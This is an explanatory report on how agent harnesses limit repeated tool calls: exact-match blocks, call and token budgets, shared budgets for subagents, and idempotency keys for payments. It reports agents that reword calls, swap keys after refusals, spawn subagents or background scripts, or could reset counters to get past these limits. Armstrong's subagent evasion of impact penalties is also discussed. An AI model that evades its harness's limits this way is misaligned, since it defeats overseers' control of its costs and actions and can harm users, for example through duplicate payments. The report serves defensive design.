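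Training reduced the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1% and the number of steps from 15.00 to 4.67, while the success rate stayed about the same. In two larger Qwen3 models (14B and 32B), it also raised success by about seven percentage points. With the blocker added, the trained 8B model looped in only 1.3% of tasks. Training had already removed many repeats that the model would otherwise have generated and the blocker would have refused, and the blocker caught most of the rest.

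Training against exact loops could have taught the model to reword its calls. The program that built the preference pairs flagged only exact repeats, and nothing in the method stopped the model from replacing them with slightly altered calls. In one training log, the average log-probability of the rejected actions fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred actions fell only slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1. The training worked mainly by making the loops unlikely, so the model could in principle have switched to any other action.

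To see what replaced the repeated calls, Chen and colleagues gave the models 250 histories that ended just before a loop and recorded the next action. The untrained model repeated the call in 15.6% of cases and the trained model in 6.0%. The share of cases in which the model ended the task with an answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0% with training. The share of actions that were neither the loop, the recorded way out of it nor an answer fell from 45.2% to 33.2%. Any rewordings would be in this last group, so the trained model mostly avoided repetition by ending the task with an answer.

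Across whole runs, near-duplicates fell from 34.3% to 19.0% of actions. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model didn't replace exact loops with near-duplicates. It is good evidence, but the trained model's runs were also much shorter, and an action early in a run has fewer previous actions to resemble. The researchers checked that the rate of exact loops had fallen at each stage of a run (in steps six to ten, for example, it fell from 22.3% to 4.1%), but they report no such check for near-duplicates.

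A short proof in the paper shows why run length matters here. Suppose that, whatever an agent does, each action it takes after a summary has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. An agent that averages at most ε repeats per task can then average at most ε/δ such actions, which is two when δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5. An agent that can't tell old actions from new ones can therefore avoid repeats only by doing less. Training with a higher learning rate produced such an agent. It looped in 0.7% of tasks, but stopped after 1.60 steps on average and solved only 19.3% of tasks.

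The researchers also penalised loops directly by subtracting reward for each looping action in fresh runs with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the last section. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to training a model under an exact-match limit. The penalty applied only to exact repeats, so a model could have escaped it by changing an argument slightly.

The penalty lowered the loop rate to 15.0%, and the success rate was 24.7%. Chen and colleagues don't report near-duplicates for this model, but two other figures suggest that it didn't learn to reword calls on a large scale. Its runs shrank from 15.00 steps to 6.39, whereas a model that kept rewording its calls would have run for about as long as before. It also ended the task at 26.0% of the 250 test points. Rewording a useless call would have avoided the penalty but brought no reward, and stopping was a simpler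 way to avoid it. A reward for each additional call could have led to a different result.

### Verbatim loops in ordinary text

Language models also repeat themselves within a single piece of text, and the usual remedies match text exactly. The simplest ones make every token that has already appeared less likely, which can damage formatting because a list needs the same line breaks and symbols many times. When Chen and colleagues tried one such penalty on their agent, the share of tasks with a loop rose from 57.3% to 65.7%, so penalizing repeated words is no substitute for limiting repeated actions.

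Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested a more selective method called DRY, which several popular programs for running open models already include. Before the model picks a token, DRY checks whether the last few tokens also occurred earlier in the text. If they did, it penalises the token that came next on that occasion. For a match of n tokens, it subtracts

λ · β^(n − L)

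from the token's score, with λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2 in the main tests. Shorter matches carry no penalty. A match of two tokens divides the odds of continuing the copy by about 2.2, a match of five divides them by about 73, and a match of ten makes the continuation practically impossible. Matching stops at line breaks, quotation marks and a few other symbols, so that the model can still produce lists and dialogue.

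In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY reduced the share of tokens that continued a copied sequence of four or more tokens, from 12.4% to 6.5%. A control that changed token scores equally often but at random had almost no effect. DRY also roughly halved the share in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it left accuracy on school mathematics almost unchanged (92.0% against 92.1%), whereas a strict ban on repeating any four tokens lowered accuracy to 81.2%.

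Weidmann and colleagues don't report whether the models began to paraphrase text they could no longer copy. They state that DRY acts only on exact repetition, not repetition of meaning. Their measures of variety count distinct runs of four tokens, so the scores would also rise if a model made the same point again in different words. When people compared 600 pairs of texts for how well they avoided loops, they preferred DRY in 48% of cases and no control in 7%. Those readers might have noticed a paraphrased loop, but the researchers didn't ask about paraphrase separately.

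A penalty on copying could also mislead a tool-using agent. If the invoice agent searched for "Marlow invoice 4471" a second time with DRY switched on, the penalty would grow with every token it copied. In a model that writes numbers one digit at a time, the penalty would be largest on the final 1. The agent might then search for invoice 4472, which would avoid the repeat but look up the wrong invoice. Weidmann and colleagues tested prompts that required exact copying, but they did not test tool calls.

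Models also fall into loops with small variations when nothing limits repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model that repeated a phrase line after line while changing the line number and the last word. A detector for exact cycles missed the loop, but one for repeated phrases caught it. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering began repeating the same ideas well before they repeated themselves word for word. Varied wording in a loop therefore does not by itself show that a block caused the variation.

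### Larger models

Agents can respond to a block on exact repeats by rewording their calls, as happened in Gumaan's printed runs, but neither study gives evidence that small models usually do this. When the harness refused duplicates, Qwen3-8B mostly proposed them again, and after training against loops it mostly stopped earlier. It is unknown how often the half-billion-parameter model reworded its calls, because the canonical count couldn't detect most rewordings.

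Larger models might reword less or more. In Gumaan's test, the larger model in each family had a weaker tendency to copy a failed call, so accidental near-copies may become rarer as models grow. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, though, and Gumaan declines to predict at what size the tendency would disappear. But a more capable model can think of more alternatives and is more likely to understand a refusal well enough to work around it.

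Stronger models still repeat calls exactly. Otani and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash, when it planned one step at a time, repeated at least one call exactly in 30% to 45% of questions on two benchmarks. Planning the whole sequence of calls in advance reduced these rates to 1.9% and 5.9%. When the model planned step by step and the search tool could use only its single best match, the rate on one of the benchmarks rose to 66.9%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of the CodeGym tasks with its full history and in 34.3% when the harness summarised that history. Nothing blocked repeats in these runs, so they show that even a strong agent would often run into an exact-match limit, but not what it would do next.

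Yang, Liu and Sun provide more direct evidence from reminders they sent to bug-fixing agents. Three identical calls in a row occurred in only 34 of 1,080 runs, whereas their detector for similar stretches of work raised an alert in 570. After a reminder about identical calls, the agent immediately switched to a different call in 80 of 164 cases, but in 60 of those 80 it began another series of identical calls later in the same run.

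In a smaller trial, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sent the same call twice in a row on three occasions. Each time it then moved on to a different call without a reminder, so the researchers decided to wait for a third identical call before stepping in. Their figures don't show how many of the new calls were rewordings of the old ones. A reminder is also weaker than a refusal, because the agent can ignore it and still get its result.

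## Budgets, and who is charged for an act

An agent can't get around a coarse budget by rewording its calls. If the invoice agent's only limit were a budget of 20 calls, the harness would refuse the 21st whether the agent had sent one query twenty times or twenty different queries once each.

### Steps, tokens, time and money

An agent can still fit more work into a budget, and how it can do so depends on what the budget caps.

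| Cap on | What counts | How an agent can do more within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Each call, as one | Put more work into each call |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Start a program that runs without the model |
| Time | Minutes since the run began | Run several calls at once |
| Money | The bill | Use services that somebody else pays for |

If the archive accepts lists, for example, one call could search for fifty invoices. A sensible programmer would also send one request instead of fifty, so this isn't necessarily evasion.

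A cap on tokens restricts long runs more than short ones, because the agent reads all the results so far after each call, which adds up to n(n + 1)/2 readings over n calls. If each result is 500 tokens long and the budget is 50,000 tokens of reading, the agent can make 13 calls. Doubling the budget to 100,000 tokens allows only 19 calls.

Providers often apply several caps together. Anthropic's developer page *Rate limits* lists one set of limits for Claude Opus 5.5 that allows 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. An agent that sent 10,000 input tokens with each request would reach the input token limit after 200 requests. Anthropic also caps monthly spending.

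Input that Anthropic's servers have stored from an earlier request doesn't count towards the token limit. A customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can therefore send 10 million if 80% of them are stored. An exact repeat uses less of the limit than a rewording, because the servers can reuse stored text only if the new text matches it.

### The token bucket

Many services limit the rate of requests with a token bucket, where a token is a permit for one request, not a piece of text. Amazon says that EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, gives each account a bucket of up to 100 tokens for typical requests that only read data. Each request removes one token, and EC2 adds 20 a second until the bucket is full. An account with a full bucket can send 100 requests at once, and then 20 a second.

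Call the capacity B and the refill rate r. In any period of t seconds, an account can make at most

B + rt

requests. With Amazon's figures, that is 300 in ten seconds and 1,300 in a minute.

The bucket avoids a weakness of counters that reset on the clock. If a limit of 100 requests a minute resets at the start of each minute, a program can send 100 requests in the last second of one minute and 100 more in the first second of the next. A bucket that holds 100 and refills at 100 a minute allows about 103 requests in any two seconds, although it can also allow 200 over a full minute.

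A bucket limits the rate of calls but not the total. Amazon's figures allow more than 1.7 million requests a day. If the invoice agent had a bucket of 20 calls that refilled at one a minute, and it got stuck at the start of an eight-hour night, it could make 500 useless searches by morning. The load on the archive would be small, but the bucket would never end the run. Setting the refill rate to zero turns the bucket into a fixed total, which is the kind of budget the invoice agent has.

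### What a budget cannot distinguish

A fixed call budget stops long tasks even when every call is useful. If a user asks for 25 invoices and each takes one search, a budget of 20 calls ends the run with five invoices still to find. Raising the budget to 25 fixes this, but it also lets an agent that is stuck on a single invoice send the same search 25 times.

The designer therefore has to set the budget for the longest task that should succeed, and an agent stuck on a short task can waste nearly all of it. A separate budget for each task helps only if someone can estimate the task's length beforehand. That is hard when the task is to find a document, because nobody knows how many searches an agent will need until it has found it.

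### Counting requests and measuring cost

A budget on calls also relies on each call using about the same amount of resources. *Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, explains that Google's engineers used to express a server's capacity in queries per second, but stopped because queries varied too much in the resources they used. They also tried to estimate a query's resource use from visible features, such as how many records it read, but a new version of the software could suddenly change how much work a query with those features required.

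Google solved this by measuring the resource itself, usually processor time. Processor time often reflects memory use too, because programs that run short of memory spend longer clearing it. In the chapter's example, a service with 10,000 processors allows Gmail up to 4,000 processor-seconds each second, Calendar 4,000, Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000. These four allowances alone add up to 13,000. Google accepts this because its customers rarely all peak at once, but the service can be overloaded even when every customer is within budget.

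Amazon limits both requests and the number of virtual machines they launch. A launch request uses one token from a small bucket for requests, and one token per machine from a separate bucket of 1,000 that refills at two tokens a second. Launching 1,000 machines empties the second bucket whether the customer makes one request or four requests for 250 each, so combining acts doesn't get around a budget that counts their effects.

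A harness has to allow or refuse a call before the call's cost is known. Anthropic handles this by estimating a request's input tokens at the start and correcting the estimate as the request runs. A harness that deducts the cost afterwards can overspend by the cost of the last call, so it also needs a cap on what any single call can spend.

Refusing a request also takes work. *Handling Overload* points out that rejecting a simple lookup can take almost as much work as answering it, so a server can be overloaded while spending most of its time on refusals. Google's client programs therefore hold back some of their own requests once their attempts over the last two minutes reach twice the number the server accepted. (Google limits retries separately.) This works because Google controls the client programs.

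### Agent code with no bound

Some developers leave the budget out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* introduces IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for missing bounds by reading an agent's source code without running it. It works in four steps:

1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, retries and limits. This is necessary because the eight programming frameworks it covers express them differently.
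2. It builds a graph that links each step to the steps that can follow it, and looks for cycles.
3. It keeps the cycles that an agent can actually reach and that make costly calls or add to stored text.
4. It discards a cycle if a firm limit covers it. A rule that stops the cycle when the model produces a certain output is not a firm limit, because the model may never produce it.

These steps produced 340 candidate failures. A language model filtered them down to 74, and the researchers confirmed the 68 mentioned earlier by reading the code. The most common kinds were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14).

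The failures were in 0.7% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers found seven more failures when they checked alerts from other methods, and they excluded agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. But the 68 failures are loops that could run forever, and nobody observed them doing so. Most would normally end when the model gave a usable answer.

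One of the loops was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each request was one message longer than the last, so a limit on identical requests would not have stopped the loop. Nineteen of the 68 loops added to their stored text in a similar way.

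A limit can also fail because it covers only part of a loop. Suppose an agent may take ten turns per attempt, and an outer program starts a new attempt whenever a checker rejects the result. Each attempt stops within ten turns, but the number of attempts is unlimited. The paper recommends that frameworks set default budgets and apply them to the whole loop.

### Agents that leave programs running

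Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents with few restrictions. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with email, a chat service and a command line. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. One tester made four attempts to draw them into endless loops:

- The tester asked an agent called Ash to check its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.
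- The tester asked Ash to record the time of each check in a file and to watch whether that file became out of date. Ash started two background scripts, neither of which had an end condition, and reported that the setup was complete.
- The tester asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, but sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.
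- The tester told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The tester had asked for continuing work in the second and fourth attempts, so these cases don't show how often agents start endless processes unprompted. They do show how little a budget may limit such processes. Starting a script takes one tool call, so a cap on steps would count a process that never ends as one step. The nine-day conversation used fewer than five tokens a minute, far too few to reach a typical rate limit, but a fixed total or an end date would have stopped it.

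In another test, a researcher disabled an agent's email server with about ten messages, each carrying an attachment of roughly 10 megabytes. A message limit would have prevented this only if it were very strict, whereas a storage limit would have applied directly to the data that caused the damage.

### A budget's key

A budget also has a key, which is the run, session, account or company charged for each call. If each account has a budget of B calls and one person controls N accounts, that person can make N × B calls. The same gap let an agent with N wordings for one search make m × N calls.

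Frequent resets can multiply a budget in the same way. The software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos* wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention. If the harness gave the agent a fresh budget of 20 calls at each wake-up, the agent could make 960 calls a day without exceeding it.

### Thirty accounts for one team

In May 2015 the organisers of ImageNet, a yearly image recognition contest, announced that a group had got around a limit on submissions (ImageNet, 2015). Entrants could send their program's answers to a server, which scored them against hidden correct answers. The rule was "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

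In June ImageNet identified the group as a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, about 24 weeks, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions. More than 40 of these were made within five days in March. The number allowed depends on whether submissions were counted against each account or against the team as a whole.

| Who has the allowance of two a week | Allowed per week | Allowed in 24 weeks |
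|---|---|---|
| The team | 2 | 48 |
| Each of five team members | 10 | 240 |
| Each of 30 accounts | 60 | 1,440 |

The team made more than four times as many submissions as a single account could have. But its accounts averaged only about seven each, so a server that counted submissions by account could have detected nothing wrong.

The limit existed because repeated testing can improve a score without improving the program. If a team submits many equally good versions, some score higher by luck, and the team can report the best one. With independent, normally distributed luck, the best of 48 versions would score about 2.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of 200 about 2.7. That gain is modest, but a team can also use each score to decide what to try next. ImageNet's organisers gave both reasons for not treating the results as directly comparable with other teams' results.

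The team apologised in a message that ImageNet published, and called the excess a mistake. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, a blog post, also quotes the team's leader, Ren Wu, defending the total. He argued that "you" in the rule meant one individual, so a paper with five authors entitled the team to about 260 submissions. The wording allows that reading, but five people could still make at most 10 submissions a week, or 20 in five days that fell in two different weeks. The team made more than 40 in five days, and used 30 accounts, more than five people needed.

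The blog post objects that Wu's reading of the rule would have rewarded teams for recruiting more members, and adds that no other team seems to have read it that way. ImageNet's organisers responded by applying their restriction to the company as a whole, asking that Baidu submit nothing for 12 months from any account or employee.

### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. The name comes from Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), who studied networks of computers that know each other only through messages. Such networks often copy a file to several participants in case one is faulty, which is useless if one computer is posing as all of them. Douceur asked whether participants could detect this without a central authority, and proved four results:

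1. A participant can demand that each identity prove it has some minimum amount of computing power. An attacker with ρ times that minimum can then present ρ identities.
2. If the participant tests identities one after another, the attacker can present any number, because the same computer can pass every test in turn.
3. If a new identity needs q existing ones to vouch for it, an attacker that already controls q identities can create as many more as it likes.
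4. If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can gain several identities. With 100 honest participants and q = 5, it can present a different identity to each group of five and end up with 20.

Douceur concluded that a large network can't prevent the attack without a central authority, because nobody can ensure that all participants have nearly equal resources and that all tests happen at once.

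Agents that create other agents raise the same problem. Suppose every agent has a budget of 20 calls and creating an agent takes one call. The invoice agent can use one call to gain 20, and the new agent can do the same. If each agent creates three others for three generations, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents with a combined budget of 800 calls, and nothing prevents a fourth generation.

A harness is in a better position than Douceur's participants because it is a central authority for the agents it runs and can record which agent created which. His result matters more once agents use outside services. If another company owns the archive and anyone can open an account, the archive's server can't distinguish forty customers from one agent with forty accounts.

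### Subagents and impact penalties

Stuart Armstrong found a related gap in impact penalties, which are terms in an AI's goal meant to stop it from changing the world too much or gaining too much power. His *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* examines a penalty that depends on how well an agent could achieve other goals.

His example is a robot on a grid. It earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and the reward is multiplied by a factor γ for each turn that passes. A red button is used to measure the robot's power. The robot starts eight turns away from the red button and incurs a penalty whenever it could reach it in fewer. The short route to the blue button passes too close to the red one, so avoiding the penalty requires a detour of 28 turns. If γ is 0.9, the reward is then 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05.

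The robot can instead build a second robot and send it along the short route, which takes nine turns. If building it takes five turns, the reward is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. There is no penalty, because the formula measures only how soon the first robot could get the red button pressed, and that robot hasn't moved. This works only if the second robot ignores the first one's orders. If it obeyed them, the first robot could order it to press the red button, which would get the button pressed sooner, and the penalty would apply.

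An obvious fix is to include the second robot's abilities in the penalty, but this requires defining a subagent. Armstrong notes that the second robot could be as simple as a boulder rolling in the right direction, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could do if it tried. The scripts that Ash left running played the boulder's role in a real case, and a harness that charged only for language-model agents would have missed them. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong warns that an imperfect definition gives an AI a reason to build something that falls just outside it.

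Armstrong also shows that the robot doesn't need to build anything. If it disables its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past the red button, because it can no longer reach it. This weakness comes from measuring what an agent could do. A budget that measures what an agent has used avoids this weakness, but it must also count what the agent's creations use. *Tackling the subagent problem* lists a cap on the physical resources an AI may use among the restrictions that subagents tend to evade.

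### One budget for all descendants

The simplest remedy is to make every new agent draw on its creator's budget. If the invoice agent has 20 calls and creates three agents, all four share those 20 calls, as do any agents the three create, so the total stays at 20 however many agents there are.

Anthropic lets a customer divide its account into workspaces with their own limits, but the limit for the whole organisation always applies, even if the workspace limits add up to more. If the organisation's limit is 40,000 input tokens a minute, two workspaces with limits of 30,000 each can use only 40,000 between them, and opening a third workspace doesn't raise that total.

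When agents share a budget, one stuck agent can use up the calls that other agents need, so each agent should also have a smaller limit of its own. Agents that run at the same time can also exceed the shared budget. If ten of them check the count when one call is left, all ten may go ahead. To prevent this, the harness must deduct each call from the shared count before running it, and must make these deductions one at a time.

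### Charging for what an agent cannot copy

A shared budget depends on knowing who created whom. When a service can't find this out, it can require each act to use up a resource that doesn't multiply with the number of accounts, such as processor time, storage or money. An agent can copy its name and instructions, but copying itself doesn't give it more of these resources.

One of Douceur's tests shows how a service could require computing time from the other side. The service sends a random number y, and the other side must find numbers x and z such that the hash of x, y and z together ends in n zeros in binary. The only known method is to try one combination after another. For n = 20, this takes about a million attempts on average, while the service can check the answer with a single hash.

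How well puzzles limit an agent with many accounts depends on when the service requires them. If it requires one puzzle per account, an agent with thirty accounts solves thirty puzzles and then has thirty full allowances every week. If it requires one per submission, 200 submissions take 200 puzzles, whether they come from one account or thirty. Extra accounts then give the agent no advantage, provided that accounts have no free allowance.

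Charging a fee or requiring puzzles still favours whoever has more resources, as Douceur's first result implies. That is acceptable for an archive that wants to cover its costs. It would not have helped ImageNet, because a large technology company could easily have solved the puzzles and the contest was meant to be fair to small teams. A contest needs to know who is taking part. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only method that could eliminate the attack. The authority must make sure that each participant gets exactly one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks, and it must cancel identities that are lost or stolen.

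Anthropic uses an easier, partial remedy. New organisations may start with lower limits that rise as they build up a history of use, which Anthropic says is partly to prevent fraud and abuse. Lower starting limits reduce the gain from opening many new accounts.

### Keeping the counter out of reach

A budget is useless if the agent can change the call count or the limit. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, and some had administrator rights on their machines. If either number were stored in such a file, an agent could reset it, perhaps by accident while tidying up old files.

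The count should therefore be kept in a program that the agent can use but not alter, such as a harness on another machine or the provider's server. Google's self-restraining clients would be a poor model, because an agent that can rewrite its client can remove the restraint. The means of stopping what an agent has started should also be outside the agent's control. A harness can end a script on the agent's own machine by shutting the machine down, but this does not stop a job that the agent has scheduled with an outside service.

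Permission to raise the limit needs the same protection as the count. Anthropic's customers can set a monthly spending limit below the company's own cap. If they reach it, they can restore access early by raising or removing the limit on a web page. An agent logged in to that page could do the same, and its request would look to the server like one from the customer.

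## What exact matching and a budget achieve together

Exact matching misses reworded calls, and a budget stops an agent only after it has used every call the budget allows. If a harness applies both limits, each rewording that gets past the exact match uses up a call from the budget. Limits are complementary when, as here, evading one uses up what the other restricts.

### The combined bound

Suppose the harness allows at most m calls with the same exact text and at most B calls in all. Two things then hold for every run, however the agent behaves:

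- The agent makes at most B calls.
- Any N calls include at least N/m different texts.

The budget caps the total. Suppose the N calls use d different texts. Each text accounts for at most m calls, so N ≤ m × d, and d ≥ N/m.

An agent with F wordings can make at most B or m × F calls, whichever is smaller. It can reach that number by sending each wording m times until it runs out of wordings or budget, so no tighter bound exists for these two limits.

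In the invoice example, the limit on identical calls, m, is 2 and the total call budget, B, is 20. A ten-word query with one synonym for each word has 1,024 versions, so exact matching alone would permit 2,048 calls. The budget alone would permit 20 identical calls. Together they permit at most 20 calls, and an agent that makes all 20 must use at least 10 wordings.

| Wordings the agent uses | Calls with exact matching alone | Calls with the budget alone | Calls with both |
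|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 20 | 20 |

In the worst case, the two limits together allow as many calls as the budget alone. Exact matching helps with agents that don't vary their wording, and it lets the designer set a more generous budget. For example, a request for 25 invoices needs a budget of 25 calls. With exact matching, an agent stuck on one invoice could run the same search only twice instead of 25 times.

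The proof assumes that both counts cover everything the agent does. If the exact-match count covers only recent calls, the minimum number of wordings holds only within that window. An agent that can open a second account gets a second budget.

The bound also counts texts, not effects. If the archive treats all the wordings alike, all 20 calls can have the same effect, so one effect can still occur B times. This wastes some work when the call is a search, but could mean paying the same bill 20 times when it is a payment.

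### When a second occurrence is already harmful

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay invoice 4471. The agent sends a payment with the note "Marlow invoice 4471", but the connection drops before confirmation arrives, so the agent tries again with the note "Invoice 4471, Marlow". An exact-text key treats these as two different actions, so even a limit of one call per text would let the second payment through. The key has to be based on the call's effect, so that every attempt to pay this invoice gets the same key.

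Payment companies use idempotency keys for this. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Stripe's developer page *Advanced error handling* explains that the customer's program creates an identifier for each operation and sends it with the request. If Stripe receives the same identifier again, it returns the stored result of the original request and doesn't charge anyone a second time. In the notation used here, k(a) is the identifier and m is 1.

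Stripe also compares the details of the two requests and returns an error if they differ, so the payment with the reworded note would fail if it carried the original key. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and would then treat a later request with that key as new. GoCardless, another payment company, promises in *Limits and Safeguards* to honour keys for at least 30 days, and warns that retrying without a key after a timeout can take the same payment twice.

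In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much keys help agents. Nine models used simulated billing, email and similar services, and the software made some requests fail in ways that left the outcome unclear. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, they found nothing when they checked, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

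Li then let every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accept a key, and changed nothing else. The duplicate rate across all models and faults in that comparison fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the original request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

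Even a more careful agent would need keys, as Li proves. Suppose a payment times out and the agent can only check the account, wait and pay again. If the original request was lost, the agent must eventually pay again to finish the task. If the request is only slow, the agent can't tell the difference until it arrives. If it arrives after the agent has stopped waiting, both payments go through.

Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In tests with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking achieved the right outcome in 84% of runs, which took 50 simulated minutes on average. With keys on every action and a harness that attached them, 94% of runs achieved the right outcome, and the average time was 1.5 simulated minutes.

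### Why the harness should assign the keys

An agent that chooses its own keys can vary them just as it varies its queries. In two of Li's runs, the agent made a new key for a retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. The agent may have changed the key to mark a new attempt, but the service processed each retry as a new operation, which caused a duplicate.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, found the same habit in agents that write code to control simulated shopping, email and payment apps. When a block of code fails halfway, some of its actions have already taken effect, and the agent often rewrites the block and runs it again. In a pilot with 17 such failures, a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to give each operation an identifier, and the software returned the stored result whenever the model reused one. The model still did harm in 5 of the 17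 cases, compared with 6 without identifiers.

For ten of the failures, the researchers assigned the correct identifiers to the calls in the failed block themselves. The software then reported three conflicts when the model tried to repeat finished work, and each time the model avoided the conflict by using a new identifier. The pilot is too small to give a reliable rate, but the model got past this limit just as rewording gets past an exact-text key.

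Small changes in a prompt can also affect which key an agent picks. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models that a request had timed out and that they could safely retry it with the original key. The prompt also showed an invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labeled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

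A harness can avoid these problems by working out the key itself, but it needs to know what to include. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's name, the type of action, its content and the current time period. A payment with a reworded note therefore gets a new key, and so does an identical retry in the next time period. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets a tool specify which fields go into the key. A payment tool could use the supplier and invoice number but leave out the note.

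Trofimov and Novikov's recordings show how hard it is to choose those fields. They found 30 harmful recoveries and checked afterwards which harmful actions would have matched an earlier successful call. Of the three keys they tried, the narrowest would have matched every harmful action in 14 of the recoveries, and the broadest in 18. But in 30 of the recorded cases, all three would also have matched actions that the task required. For instance, after an order failed and the agent emptied its shopping cart, it had to add the same product again.

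In one task, gpt-oss-20b kept creating copies of the same address under new names. Only the broadest key matched these copies, because it ignored the name and street, and so it treated any two new addresses as the same. The figures are also optimistic, because they don't account for an agent changing its call after a refusal.

Taking the key from the task is safer than taking it from the call. Stripe suggests deriving it from an object such as a shopping cart. In the invoice example, the harness could create a key when the user approves the payment, then attach it to every attempt, whatever the agent writes. Li recommends that a harness keep one key per intended action and replace any key the agent supplies on a retry. If the user pays the same rent every month, each month's payment gets its own key, even though the requests look almost identical.

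The harness still has to match each call to an approved payment. If the payment tool accepted only an approval number, the harness could do this without comparing wording.

The service must also detect duplicate requests, because a network can deliver one request twice and no harness can stop the second copy after the request has left. Designers may also forget to require keys from agents. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout system that requires a key for requests through its ordinary web interface but lets agents complete a purchase through their own interface without one.

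Preventing duplicates also doesn't tell the agent whether the original payment went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tests a system that records each action before sending the request and checks the outcome with the service after a failure. When the researchers removed that check, uncertain outcomes remained unresolved.

A key doesn't prevent a harmful act the first time an agent performs it. Of Trofimov and Novikov's 30 harmful recoveries, 10 involved deletions or new mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product. A spending cap wouldn't prevent a wrong order either, but it would limit the cost.

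### Three systems with layered limits

*Handling Overload* describes two limits that Google combines on retries. The first allows up to three attempts in total for a request that an overloaded server rejects. If programs start with 1,000 requests a second and the servers reject most of them, retries can still push the load to almost 3,000 a second. The second limit lets each program retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests, which reduces the load to about 1,100 a second.

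Attempts are capped at three because a request that has failed three times has probably met a widespread overload, so another attempt is unlikely to help. If only a few servers are overloaded, few requests should need a retry, so 10% is enough. Both limits are needed. Every request could be sent three times under the cap alone, while under the 10% rule alone, a busy program could retry one hopeless request many times because its other traffic would keep the ratio low.

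Google also allows retries only from the program directly above an overloaded service. If three programs in a chain each made three attempts, one user request could become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the service at the bottom of the chain.

These limits work because Google's programs identify which requests are retries. If an agent rewords a rejected query, the agent's program counts the new version as an original request, so X grows and neither limit applies. A quota on processor time would still count the work done on the reworded query.

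The coding agent that Bui describes began with a cap on steps and a counter for consecutive reads. These limits were slow, and they were too coarse because they reacted to repeated use of a tool even when the arguments differed. The fingerprint check, added later, warns the model when three of its last 20 calls are identical.

If the agent repeats the call after the warning, the harness pauses and prompts the user to allow or deny it. Bui explains that a model can ignore a warning but can't get past a halt. The step cap still limits agents that keep changing their calls.

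In *RADAgent*, Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses an open model with 30 billion parameters to process genetic data in 16 steps. When the model repeats an identical call, the harness tells it to stop using tools and write a summary. If that fails, a cap of 200 calls ends the step. In the recorded runs, the message stopped 12 of 14 loops and the cap ended the other two.

The message ended the loop in 12 steps, of which 8 succeeded and 4 still failed. The researchers also tested the harness with two simulated models. One stopped after four turns, when it received the message. The other kept going after every message and always ran until the cap.

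Hitting the cap didn't always mean failure either. In 16 full runs, the model reached the 200-call cap six times on steps whose output files were already complete. The harness checked the files and marked these steps as successful. A model that kept varying its calls would waste its budget this way, since only identical calls trigger the message, but the figures don't show whether that happened here.

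### When layers multiply protection

Adding a second limit seems to multiply protection. If each of two limits misses 10% of harmful repeats, one might expect both to miss only 1%. That is correct only if the limits fail independently. In general,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

If both limits compare exact text, any rewording that gets past one also gets past the other. The second factor is then 1, and the two limits together still miss 10%. If the failures have a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate in this example is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.5 makes it 5.5%, compared with 1% for independent limits.

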